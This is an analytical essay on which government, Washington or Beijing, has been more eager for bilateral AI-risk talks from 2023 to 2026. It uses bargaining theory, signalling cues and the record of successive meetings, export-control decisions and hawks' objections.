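Governments look for evidence of eagerness in how others arrange meetings. The political scientist Robert Trager made this point in *Roundtable XII-6* by Goldstein, Fearon and colleagues (2021), a discussion of a book on wartime diplomacy. He wrote that states draw inferences from the mere fact of talks, and that even raising a topic can be revealing. In the mid-nineteenth century, the Russian tsar mentioned to a British envoy, George Hamilton Seymour, the idea of dividing up the Ottoman Empire, and many people concluded that the tsar intended to bring about the empire's collapse.

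A small piece of evidence can change B's demand. Suppose B initially puts the chance that A is eager at 40%, so it would ask for 4. Then A proposes the next round of talks. B thinks an eager government would propose first six times in ten, and a lukewarm one three times in ten. Out of 100 governments, 40 eager and 60 lukewarm, 24 of the eager ones and 18 of the lukewarm ones would propose first. B now puts the chance that A is eager at 24 out of 42, or 57%, and asks for 10.

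The following cues are probably the most useful, though each of them can mislead:

- Who proposes the talks. An eager government is more likely to ask first, and to ask again after a refusal. But a government may also propose talks it doesn't much want in order to look reasonable, or so that its rival takes the blame for refusing.
- Who announces them. A leader who announces an agreement early and in detail probably expects credit for it at home, and would be embarrassed if it fell apart. A quieter government may be indifferent, or it may simply publish little about anything.
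- The rank and expertise of the delegation. Senior officials have little time to spare, so sending one suggests that the meeting matters. Sending engineers who test AI models suggests an interest in the technical work. A senior delegation without any engineers may be more interested in the relationship as a whole, or in other issues on the agenda.
- Deadlines. A government that needs a result before a summit or an election can't wait as long as one with no date in mind. Its rival can read the same calendar and delay until the last week.
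- Measures held back. If a government postpones a sanction or an export rule just before a meeting, it has given something up, which makes this stronger evidence than a warm speech. Outsiders still have to establish that the measure was ready, and that officials did not delay it for some other reason, such as objections from industry.

Governments reveal still more when they negotiate over several issues at once. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) points out that when governments trade concessions on one issue for concessions on another, each learns what the other is willing to fight for and what it considers less important. If A offers to cut a tariff in return for an incident channel, B learns that A cares more about the channel than about the tariff. A may have made the offer to secure the talks, but the offer also gives B a reason to demand a larger concession.

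An eager A would like to look indifferent, since in the example it keeps 6 if B thinks it is lukewarm and nothing if B is convinced it is eager. This is hard to keep up in an open political system. Legislators publicly ask ministers what a dialogue is for, and ministers defending it have to explain why it matters. Officials talk to journalists, former officials write articles, and companies lobby for the rules they want. B's embassy can follow all of this, so A's negotiators will not be very convincing if they describe the talks as a minor favour to B.

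An eager government can also easily claim to be indifferent, so B should give such claims little weight, whoever makes them. Missing a round of talks is better evidence of indifference because an eager government loses more by it than a lukewarm one does. A closed government can hide its eagerness more easily because fewer people speak for it in public. But it may also find it harder to convince a rival when it really is indifferent, since the rival can't check.

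### Refusing to talk in wartime

Some governments refuse to talk because they worry about looking weak. *The Costs of Conversation* (Mastro, 2019) argues that this worry explains much of the diplomatic silence in wars. Leaders fear that the enemy will see a willingness to talk as weakness and fight harder or longer. They agree to direct talks when they think they have shown enough strength to avoid that impression and believe the enemy has little capacity to escalate.

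Mastro tested the argument on four sets of decisions in three Asian wars. China refused talks early in the Korean War and accepted them later. In the 1962 war between China and India, China was willing to talk throughout, while India refused. North Vietnam refused direct talks with the United States for years before agreeing, because its leaders worried that Washington would take agreement as a sign that the bombing was working. Kristopher Ramsay, a reviewer in the discussion by Goldstein and colleagues, considered Mastro's standard of evidence strict, because Mastro counted the fear of looking weak as an important cause only if documents showed leaders discussing it prominently.

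American officials had the same worry. In August 1964, National Security Adviser McGeorge Bundy wrote that Washington could accept a conference on Vietnam "after, but only after" it had established a clear pattern of pressure on the North. Mastro and Siegel (2023) quote this memorandum in *Talking to the Enemy* and argue that the later American build-up made it safer for Washington to offer talks. American aircraft flew about 4,000 attack sorties a month at the end of 1965 and 12,000 a month by October 1966.

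Mastro and Siegel also built a formal model of the problem. One state decides whether to open talks, and if it does, its enemy makes a single final offer. The enemy knows that only states weary enough of the war will open talks, so it offers just enough to satisfy the least war-weary of them. That state ends up no better off than if it had kept fighting, and worse off if opening talks harms it at all. If it therefore decides not to open talks, the next least war-weary state is in the same position, and so on. In the end no state opens talks, unless some are so desperate that they would do so even to get nothing.

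The same reasoning would apply to A if B could make one final demand. By proposing a dialogue, A would show that it valued one, and B would set its demand accordingly. If proposing also drew even a little criticism at home, A might not propose at all. But governments often propose talks in peacetime, so the model leaves something out. One likely omission is that B rarely gets to make a single final demand. If the two can haggle, A expects to keep part of the gain, which can outweigh some criticism.

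Mastro's theory should also be applied to AI talks with care because Mastro designed it mainly for limited wars between states, in which the enemy can respond to a sign of weakness with bombs. In peacetime, B would have to respond by asking for more or by tightening something like a trade restriction. James Fearon, another reviewer in the same discussion, compared Mastro's argument with the "ratchet effect", in which a state that agrees to one demand reveals that it will go at least that far, and its opponent can then push further because no contract prevents this. This part of the argument applies more easily to peacetime, since no court will make a government keep a promise not to ask again.

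The reviewers also suggested other reasons a state might refuse to talk. Fearon thought it might want total victory, or believe its enemy would break any deal. Trager gave the example of Austria-Hungary, whose leaders feared before the First World War that negotiations would prevent the war they wanted. Trager also doubted that pressure always makes states less willing to talk, since military defeats helped force Russia to negotiate an end to the Crimean War.

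B may stay away from a dialogue because it is holding out for a concession or because it has no use for the talks, so A can't safely conclude that B is keen but afraid to show it.

Ramsay argued that agreeing to talk is a sign of weakness only if states normally refuse, because nobody would learn anything from an offer if every state were always willing to talk. Mastro accepted that the link between talking and weakness was probably a social convention that states could change. Mastro proposed that the United States announce that it will always talk to an enemy from the first day of a war, but warned that China might take even this as evidence that Washington was unwilling to make the sacrifices needed to defend its allies.

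### Does eagerness give political influence?

The threat at the start of this section depends on B being able to turn A's interest in the talks into a concession on something else. Wagner (1988), in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, argued that A's greater interest isn't enough to make this possible. He was answering scholars such as Keohane and Nye, who treated unequal dependence as a source of power. He agreed that a government that needs a relationship less may get better terms within it. But to get a political concession as well, it has to offer an exchange that leaves both governments better off than if they had bargained only over the gains from the relationship. According to Wagner, whether such an exchange exists doesn't depend on which government is more dependent, or by how much.

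Suppose A and B have already bargained over the talks, and A gives B tariff relief worth 4, which leaves each of them with 6. B then asks A to change its position on a territorial dispute. A would lose 6 from the change, and B would gain 5. B has already used its bargaining advantage to get the tariff relief, so A will want at least 6 in return. B would have to give up at least 6 to gain 5, so it should drop the demand.

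If A would lose only 3 from the change, B could give up the tariff relief in exchange, and each government would end up with 7. B could make the same trade even if it were the more eager government.

Wagner's argument also undermines the original threat, in which B demanded a concession that would lose A 6 and gain B 5, leaving A with 4 and B with 7. If A offered 5.5 in tariff relief instead, A would have 4.5 and B would have 7.5, so both should prefer it. A's eagerness affects how much B can get, but not which concession is best to trade. Even if Washington badly wanted AI talks, for example, Beijing could obtain a change in American policy on Taiwan only if Washington would lose less from that change than from other concessions of similar value to Beijing. The same applies to what Washington could obtain if Beijing were keener on the talks.

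In 1945, the economist Albert Hirschman used German trade policy in the 1930s to argue that even ordinary trade between large and small countries creates political power. But Wagner noted that Germany paid eastern European countries more than world market prices for their exports, and some readers took this subsidy to be the real source of German influence. That reading would fit Wagner's theory, because Germany would have been buying its influence, though Hirschman denied that such subsidies were necessary.

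Wagner's conclusion depends on the two governments reaching an agreement that neither could improve without hurting the other. He acknowledged that his model has only two actors, both with complete information. When B is unsure how eager A is, they may not reach such an agreement. B may demand 10 from a lukewarm A and lose talks that both wanted. B may also hold out for a major security concession because it wrongly thinks A would readily agree.

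Wagner's argument is also weaker when B has not yet gained anything for taking part. He concluded that a large country that has already set its tariffs to get the best possible terms has no political influence left to gain from its trade. An AI dialogue has no equivalent to these tariffs. The governments can bargain over the agenda, the venue or how much they reveal about an incident, but these may be worth little to B, so it may still have most of its bargaining advantage left to use.

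A's position is worst if it has no smaller concession to offer. Suppose A can offer only the concession that loses it 6 and gives B 5. Nash's rule would then favour making the concession, because the product of the two sides' gains is 4 × 7 = 28 with it and 10 × 2 = 20 without it. A therefore has some reason to keep smaller concessions available, such as changes to individual tariffs or visa rules, even though having them on the agenda also makes it easier for B to ask A to concede something.

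## Which side has wanted AI talks more, and how can one tell?

To apply the bargaining examples of A and B to Washington and Beijing, one has to know which government would give up more on other issues to keep the AI talks going. Neither has said how much it would give up, so outsiders have to infer it from the record of each meeting, using cues like those described earlier.

The best evidence of which side wanted AI talks more would be a concession on another issue made to get them. The accounts of the meetings from 2023 to 2026 contain many statements but no clear case of either government making such a concession.

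### Woodside and Geneva

The fullest public account of how the talks began comes from Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (11 May 2026). At Woodside in November 2023, Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel for AI, and they authorised the talks that followed. Sullivan believed they were convinced "at a conceptual level" of the need for cooperation, but he thought "their level of urgency was considerably lower than ours" and that they expected a long process.

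The Geneva meeting six months later fits this description. According to four people who attended, a large American delegation arrived with high hopes and was quickly disappointed. The Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls. The Los Angeles Times names only one participant, Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the US State Department, so a Chinese account might differ.

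The two governments' own statements lend the story some support. A spokesperson for the US National Security Council said the Americans had stressed the importance of safe and trustworthy AI and raised concerns about its misuse, including by China (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). She added that Washington wanted to keep communication open. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania acknowledged that AI poses risks, but also reported taking "a stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure", which by then included limits on American investment in Chinese AI companies as well as the chip controls.

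Both governments used the meeting to complain. The American complaint was at least about AI risk, while the Chinese one was about policies Washington could change.

Brookings' contrast between American technical experts and Chinese diplomats is weaker evidence than it looks. The American delegation also included the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, so Chinese diplomats would have had reason to raise those controls even if Beijing had been worried about AI risk.

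The Chinese officials may also have been hiding how much they cared. Remler doubts that Beijing is as uninterested in artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do any intellectual task a human can) as it has claimed, or as ignorant of the risks. He points out that Chinese technologists follow the American field closely. If he is right, the officials may have called the risks academic as a negotiating tactic.

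Sullivan thinks the lack of interest was real. In his view, Chinese leaders found talk of losing control of AI abstract because they did not expect AI to develop that way in China, where the government cared more about using it in factories and other industries. The way China has used its money and computing power fits this view, but it also fits Remler's, since companies that can't get enough chips or capital to build the largest models have to do something else. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, noted that leading publicly listed Chinese AI companies were worth about $20 billion each when OpenAI was worth close to $800 billion.

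The disagreement matters for bargaining because Washington would have needed to offer something to get a serious discussion of risk if Beijing was indifferent, but could have waited if Beijing was only pretending to be. The record isn't enough to tell which was true, but Sullivan had direct contact with Xi and Wang, and nothing China did in Geneva suggests it would have made concessions to get the meeting.

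### Wanting a dialogue without wanting to discuss risk

Chris McGuire, a former White House official who is wary of the talks, says that Beijing "has long sought" an AI dialogue with Washington. This seems to contradict Sullivan, but both could be right, because Beijing could want regular meetings on AI without worrying much that an AI system might escape human control. The meetings would give Chinese officials a chance to press their case on export controls, learn about American plans, and present China as one of the two countries that matter in AI.

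Some invented numbers show how much difference the agenda can make. Suppose that Washington values a discussion of AI risk at 8 and Beijing values it at 1. If they discuss nothing else, Washington is much more eager, and under the equal split described earlier it would owe Beijing a side payment of 3.5. Now suppose they add export controls to the agenda. Beijing gains 5 from the chance to argue against the controls, and Washington loses 2 because the argument takes up time and puts its policy under pressure. Each government now values the meeting at 6, so neither owes the other a side payment, and Washington has in effect compensated Beijing by accepting a broader agenda.

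Geneva looks a lot like this second case, so McGuire's claim is plausible if it refers to AI talks in general. For talks about risk in particular, the evidence from 2024 suggests the opposite. Keaten and Chan noted that China also wanted the United Nations to lead AI governance, so a two-country forum may not have been its first choice.

There were signs of more Chinese interest by early 2026. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), a newsletter article, lists two. In January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official AI dialogue to resume at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In February, Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. Neither was speaking for the government, and both had a largely foreign audience. But they spoke before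 a new American model caused alarm that spring, so that alarm can't explain all of the Chinese interest.

### Lima and the lull of 2025

Sullivan called the November 2024 Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons "a breaking of the seal" because it proved that the two governments could agree on something about AI. The Los Angeles Times describes the statement as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether, which probably overstates what they agreed. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua University scholar who wants the two governments to build on the statement, thinks a total ban on AI in those systems is unrealistic.

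The Lima agreement is evidence against the view that Beijing would discuss AI risk only in exchange for US concessions. Biden had about two months left in office, which should have made it easier for Beijing to press him for concessions, yet Sullivan mentions none, on chips or anything else. The most likely reason is that the promise required Beijing to give up very little. Both presidents made the same commitment, it included no inspections, and neither government was likely to want a machine deciding whether to start a nuclear war. Xi's agreement shows that he was willing to make an undemanding promise about AI risk, but not much about what he would have given up for a dialogue.

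Sullivan says he then advised the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but found them "far more laissez-faire" and not particularly interested. He served the rival party, so his description may be unflattering, but the absence of any official AI dialogue in 2025 supports it. A year later, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, explained the attitude by saying that American policymakers saw AI as a winner-take-all race and that almost none of them supported formal talks with China on governing it.

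Beijing's interest in 2025 is harder to judge. If it had been very eager, it might have offered Trump something to restart the talks, and there is no public sign that it did. But a private offer that Washington turned down might never have become public. Both governments may have had about equally little interest in talks, in which case neither could have gotten major concessions from the other in exchange for a meeting.

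### Mythos and the Beijing summit

That changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model. Officials and people in the industry regarded it as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into government databases, banks and healthcare systems. According to the Los Angeles Times, it alarmed both governments, and their officials quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. On the Sunday before the trip, a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted to use the leaders' meeting to start discussing such a channel.

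Bessent seems to have been especially worried. After meeting the heads of America's largest banks to discuss their vulnerabilities, he advised colleagues that the government should review new models before release. AI companies objected, and the White House assured them that any reviews would be voluntary. The administration was therefore more willing to talk to China about dangerous models than to impose rules on the American companies that build them. Talks required less of it than rules would have, so its willingness to talk is evidence that it was alarmed, but not that it would give anything up.

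Chinese interest rose too. Sullivan said in May that Beijing's "level of urgency and their stake in it has gone up". The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited Mythos as an example of how fast AI was advancing. Its researchers warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, among others. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, listed AI safety alongside climate change as a challenge that China and the United States share. In 2024, the Chinese officials who met the Americans in Geneva had treated similar warnings as theoretical, though they are different people from the Chinese writers cited here.

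If both governments became more eager by the same amount, neither gained leverage. In the earlier example, if a frightening new model raised the value of the talks from 10 to 14 for A and from 2 to 6 for B, A's payment would still be 4.

The alarm over Mythos arguably raised China's stake in talks more than America's. An American company had built the model, so American officials, unlike Chinese officials, could ask the company what the model could do and start protecting their own banks. As long as the most capable models are American, a channel for reporting AI incidents would probably carry more warnings from Washington to Beijing than the other way round.

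But the Americans also wanted something that only Beijing could provide. Bessent said the talks would be "aimed at halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors. Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone can use to run the model. Washington can't stop this by regulating American companies. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had already objected to one possible remedy, writing that AI security should not become an excuse for treating open-source models as a security threat. Beijing could therefore be more eager to discuss incident warnings while Washington was more eager to discuss proliferation, and they could trade concessions on the two without discussing chips.

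After the summit, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had held a constructive exchange on AI and agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue, but it gave no details of the agenda. On the American side, Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements, along with those on trade and investment. He would have praised his own president's summit in almost any case, but he chose to rank AI among its top three achievements.

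Bessent also expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, a timetable that Beijing had not confirmed. The first session took place about eighteen weeks after the summit. If Chinese officials caused the delay, that would suggest they were less eager, but it isn't clear who caused it. Bessent was not courting them that summer. In June, he called a Chinese lead the main AI danger facing the United States and threatened retaliation if anyone tried to "weaponise supply chains", according to *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026).

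### New York and Washington

Press coverage of the September meetings makes the Americans look like the keener side. eNCA ran its article on the New York session, where Bessent's and He Lifeng's teams discussed a channel for AI concerns, under the headline *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that American officials then announced plans for the incident line before Trump and Xi met. The White House also published the result of the summit first, on the evening of 25 September. Beijing did not immediately comment, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

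These three signs of American eagerness may not be independent, because they could all come from one cause, such as the Trump administration's habit of publicising its deals early. Suppose the two governments are at first thought equally likely to be the keener one, and each sign is one and a half times as likely if Washington is keener than if Beijing is. If the signs are independent, together they raise the odds for Washington to about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77%. If they all come from one cause, they count as a single sign, and the probability is only 60%.

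The order of the announcements is particularly weak evidence. Beijing's silence that evening wasn't specific to AI, since the White House had also just announced a coal deal, tariff cuts and the arrival of two pandas. The host of a summit also has an obvious reason to advertise its results, and in May, when Trump was the visitor, it was Beijing that formally announced a dialogue.

Beijing published its own account the next day. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI dialogue seventh, between drug enforcement and pandas. The fourth item is the two presidents' recollection that their countries were allies in the Second World War, so the list probably isn't in order of importance, and the AI dialogue's low position doesn't necessarily show indifference.

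The choice of ministry may be more informative. The foreign ministry had spoken for China after Geneva and again in May. This time a commerce ministry spokesperson, He Yadong, made the announcement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). He said the two governments had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, and that follow-up work would continue there. The dialogue was the first only under that mechanism, since the Geneva talks came earlier. Using a trade channel would suit a government that hoped to trade AI talks for something else. But Washington had made much the same choice by putting its Treasury secretary in charge.

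As far as anyone can tell, neither government made a concession to get the incident channel. The summit produced reciprocal tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country, and China agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028. The coal deal is a Chinese concession of sorts, but such purchases are common in trade negotiations, and none of the reports connect it to AI. The United States did not loosen chip controls in return for the channel.

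The leaders' attitudes also make it harder to tell which side wants talks more. Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control. Bessent, the main American advocate of the talks, had warned two weeks earlier that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. Someone who believes that may very much want a dialogue but is unlikely to give up advanced chips for it.

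The best evidence that Beijing's interest had changed since Geneva appeared after the summit. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in November's AI dialogue?"), Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out three subjects for the next round. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side had told the account that time was very short in September, so the two governments planned to take up specific problems in November.

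- The governments would work out how to classify AI risks, including what counts as a "major risk" or a serious loss of control.
- They would settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if a government fails to report one.
- They would place AI governance in a broader framework in which China takes a full part and more countries have a say.

The second subject is surprisingly demanding because it includes deadlines for reporting accidents and consequences for missing them. A government that wanted only the prestige of a meeting would have little reason to suggest these. The list also leaves out export controls, which Chinese officials had quickly raised in Geneva. They may no longer have needed to bring chips into the AI talks, because their commerce officials could discuss them with the same Americans in the same trade consultations. The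 article is good evidence that China's interest has changed, but it came from a state media account and does not commit the government to anything, so it shows little about what Beijing would concede.

### Shenzhen and the round due in November

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November that the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) ("US Treasury secretary: US and China begin a new round of AI dialogue") reports that he also said the dialogue had begun at Trump's direction. If that is right, the initiative was American. But cabinet members tend to give their president credit, and Chinese scholars had called for a new dialogue months earlier.

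When the presidents met on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety. Xinhua's readout includes remarks by Trump on relations in general and on Taiwan, but none on AI. In his public opening remarks, Trump spoke about Iran, the Strait of Hormuz and the balance of trade, and said he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers", according to Ng. The Republicans had just lost the midterm elections, and George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that a farm deal could help Trump in agricultural states. Trump seems more likely to have made a concession that week for Chinese purchases of American crops than for AI talks.

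The Commerce Department had also tightened the chip rules three days before the meeting, a step that a government desperate to please Beijing would probably have delayed. Yet the next day Bessent called the understanding on human involvement in military AI one of the major achievements of Trump's trip, AsiaOne reported.

In the Chinese account, it was Xi who pressed for AI safety, while in the American account AI safety was one of Trump's successes. Both governments evidently think being responsible about AI looks good, which is a reason to discount both accounts. Xi also had other listeners in mind, since he had called for more cooperation on AI in a speech to business leaders in Shenzhen.

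It is unclear whether the separate round due in November took place. On 24 November, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("The China–US AI dialogue: what should they discuss next?"), Gilad Abiri still described the next dialogue as set for that month. Neither the Chinese readout from Shenzhen nor the Reuters report of Bessent's comments mentions a separate session, a delegation or a result. Brookings scheduled an online discussion for 23 November, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), on how the two governments were moving forward with the dialogue and the incident channel.

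The governments may have decided that the presidents' conversation would be enough. In September they had promised only a further "exchange", without saying who would take part. Or the round may have been delayed, as the first one was in the summer. A missed round would be useful evidence about eagerness only if it were clear which government had put it off.

### Who in each country wants the talks?

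So far "Washington" has mostly meant Bessent. He publicly disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about restrictions on AI chips, although he played down the disagreement after Shenzhen. Bessent leads the talks, but Lutnick's department issues the chip licences. If Beijing asked for chips in exchange for its cooperation, Bessent couldn't deliver them on his own, however much he valued the dialogue.

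The American AI industry is divided too. Some people in the industry who most fear superintelligence have told the administration that talks with China are an existential necessity. Anthropic has championed diplomacy, but some people inside the company worry that Beijing could use the talks to restrain American industry while China is behind. Others in the industry objected even to the suggestion of government oversight at home. Two industry sources told the Los Angeles Times that insiders were advising the administration to seek deals on specific risks instead of one sweeping agreement.

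Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could move first if the federal government was slow. California could perhaps build some trust by sharing its experience of regulating AI, but it can't loosen export controls or cut tariffs. A House committee has backed tighter chip rules, so members of Congress are at least as likely to make a concession harder as to push for one.

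Scholars in China who write about the talks generally favour them, with conditions. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and suggests joint exercises and technical exchanges on testing. She worries, among other things, that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Cai wants both countries to share information on safety incidents, but says China would not accept "being folded passively into" rules that the Americans had defined alone. The newsletter points out that such views help shape the Chinese debate but are not official policy.

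Chinese AI companies may care more about chips than about talks. Remler said that leaders of China's top laboratories had complained openly about their lack of computing power, and that some thought they might never catch up with their American competitors. If Beijing could get chips by cooperating on safety, these companies would presumably benefit whether or not they worried about AI's risks.

Bargaining leverage depends on how much the people who can grant concessions want talks. Beijing could easily overestimate Washington's eagerness if it listened mainly to researchers and former officials. Americans who meet Chinese experts mainly at international conferences could also overestimate Beijing's eagerness, because the scholars who attend are probably the ones who want to talk.

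### A judgement for each period

| Period | Which government was more eager for talks on AI risk? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to May 2024 | Washington | Fairly high |
| Rest of 2024 | Washington, probably by less | Moderate |
| 2025 | Neither showed much interest; Beijing perhaps slightly more | Low |
| Spring and summer 2026 | Both became keener; too close to call | Low |
| September to November 2026 | Beijing perhaps slightly more on incident reporting, Washington on proliferation | Low |

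Confidence is highest for the first period because participants have described what happened, and the two governments' statements broadly agree with their accounts. The evidence for 2026 is mostly announcements and speeches by officials who want credit for the result. The first two judgements also depend heavily on American witnesses, so a frank account from a Chinese negotiator could change them.

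Only a concession would show which side has wanted the talks more in the latest period. One opportunity will come in mid-December, when Trump and Xi expect to meet in Miami. They still have to complete the tariff cuts and decide what happens to a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. If either government accepted worse trade terms to get a firm date for the next AI round, that would be the first clear sign of how much it values the talks.

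## Why do American hawks fear that talks bring legitimacy or concessions?

Washington has made no clear concession to get AI talks, but some Americans expect that it will. Mike Gallagher, a Republican who then chaired the House of Representatives' select committee on China, voiced this suspicion before the talks began, in the *Wall Street Journal* in June 2023, five months before Biden and Xi met at Woodside. Gallagher (2023) argued that Biden was reviving "zombie engagement", his term for an approach to Beijing that had failed for 30 years. *Gallagher's Zombie Militarism*, a hostile commentary by Larison, quotes Gallagher's central complaint: "We give up the farm simply to get to the negotiating table."

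Gallagher thought Washington would make concessions twice, first to get a meeting and then at the meeting itself, because its officials would need "deliverables" to justify having come. The second set of concessions could arise even if both governments were equally keen at the start, because a minister who has announced a dialogue loses more from its failure than one who never proposed it.

The op-ed was mainly about economic ties. Critics of the AI talks have at least five more specific worries: that Beijing will demand technology in exchange for attending, win lighter terms by claiming to be weak, gain standing as a responsible power, use long talks to hold off tougher measures, and gain know-how from the discussions.

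### Selling attendance for technology

Chris McGuire led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing views safety dialogues as a chance to get the technology it needs to catch up. Writing before the May 2026 summit, he put China about eight months behind the United States and thought its leaders worried more about falling further behind than about terrorists misusing AI. If so, they would gain little from discussing risk and would attend mainly for what they could get in return.

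His main evidence is that the Chinese delegation complained about export controls in Geneva. He adds that Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called those controls the biggest constraint on the country's AI development. But complaining about the controls isn't the same as refusing to meet until they change, and the Chinese officials attended the Geneva talks.

McGuire also cites China's long refusal to accept serious arms control with the United States. Leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and argued that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. McGuire notes that China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Nine months after that crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. This history makes it likely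 that Beijing would resist limits on its own AI, but it is weaker evidence that Beijing would demand concessions for attending a meeting that sets no limits.

McGuire approved of the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but thought there was probably no other military capability for which both governments would give up the advantages of AI. If Beijing confirmed the wider understanding on military AI that Bessent described after Shenzhen, McGuire's forecast would look too pessimistic. However, a rule requiring human involvement would still let both militaries use a great deal of AI.

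Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment gives the best reply in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026). He accepts McGuire's account of Geneva and also rejects any trade of chips for safety, but he thinks China has changed since 2024. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's. If Beijing now wants to discuss risk for its own sake, it has less reason to stay away when Washington refuses to talk about chips.

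Events in November fit Singer's view a little better. A new Commerce Department rule restricted sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and required licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Xi still met Trump three days later and asked for closer coordination on AI safety. This is only modest evidence that Beijing would attend AI talks without American concessions, because Xi may have kept the meeting for the sake of other goals.

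### Did Washington pay with chips?

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said in September that Trump had "negotiated away our export controls", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Nvidia's H200 chip is the obvious test of that claim. Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow sales of the chip to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put this into effect in January, when officials stopped presuming they would refuse a licence and began judging applications case by case.

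There is no public sign that AI talks were under discussion when Trump made this decision, that Beijing offered something on AI in return, or that American officials gave the talks as a reason, any of which would help connect the decision to the talks. According to Sullivan, the Trump team had little interest in an AI dialogue until the alarm over Mythos, which began about four months after the announcement.

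Trump allowed the H200 chip sales in exchange for a 25% fee for the US government, according to a legal note on JD Supra. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that Trump said the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, and that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said it would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

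Any hidden reason behind the official ones is more likely to be company lobbying than AI safety. Roll Call notes that Trump had cultivated a personal relationship with Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wanted Huang kept out of the negotiations during Xi's visit because she thought he would bargain away export controls for his own profit. The White House replied that it ran the most rigorous export control regime in modern history.

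According to Nvidia, the government granted the licences in May 2026, the same month Trump and Xi agreed at their summit to launch the AI dialogue, so a hawk could reasonably suspect a link. But the summit also covered trade and investment, and companies had been able to apply on the new terms since January. H200 sales in China also made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter, so if the licences were a concession for AI talks, China had gained little from it by then.

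The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) suggested that the January rule was probably meant to increase American leverage before that spring's diplomacy. This is plausible, since a government that decides licences one at a time can approve or withhold them as negotiations go on. But it was an outsider's guess, and it concerned relations with China in general.

Washington has used export controls as a bargaining tool in trade talks. In the truce of late 2025, it paused a planned expansion of the controls and lifted some tariffs. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, told a conference held by the research company Kharon that this was only a one-year commitment and that China often fails to honour its own commitments. The pause was a concession, but it was part of a trade deal that the two governments made before they revived the AI talks. It still gives hawks a reason to worry,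 because Beijing now knows that Washington will negotiate over export controls and so has more reason to raise them in any meeting, including one about AI.

Some hawks would sell chips to China. In 2025, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*, Moolenaar suggested allowing sales of chips slightly better than the best China could mass-produce, while limiting China's total AI computing power to 10% of America's. The US can therefore license chip exports to keep China dependent, even if China hasn't demanded them.

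### Pleading weakness

*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* describes what it calls a familiar pattern, in which Beijing says it is behind the United States and negotiators end up giving it a handicap and larger concessions. The article cites two precedents, China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) and its cybersecurity negotiations with the Obama administration. It says Washington now believes both agreements disadvantaged American companies.

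An AI agreement could handicap the United States even if its terms were the same for both countries. For example, it might require each government to notify the other before a company trained a model above some very large size. McGuire expected China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms. If only American companies had enough chips to train models that large, only Washington would have to send notifications.

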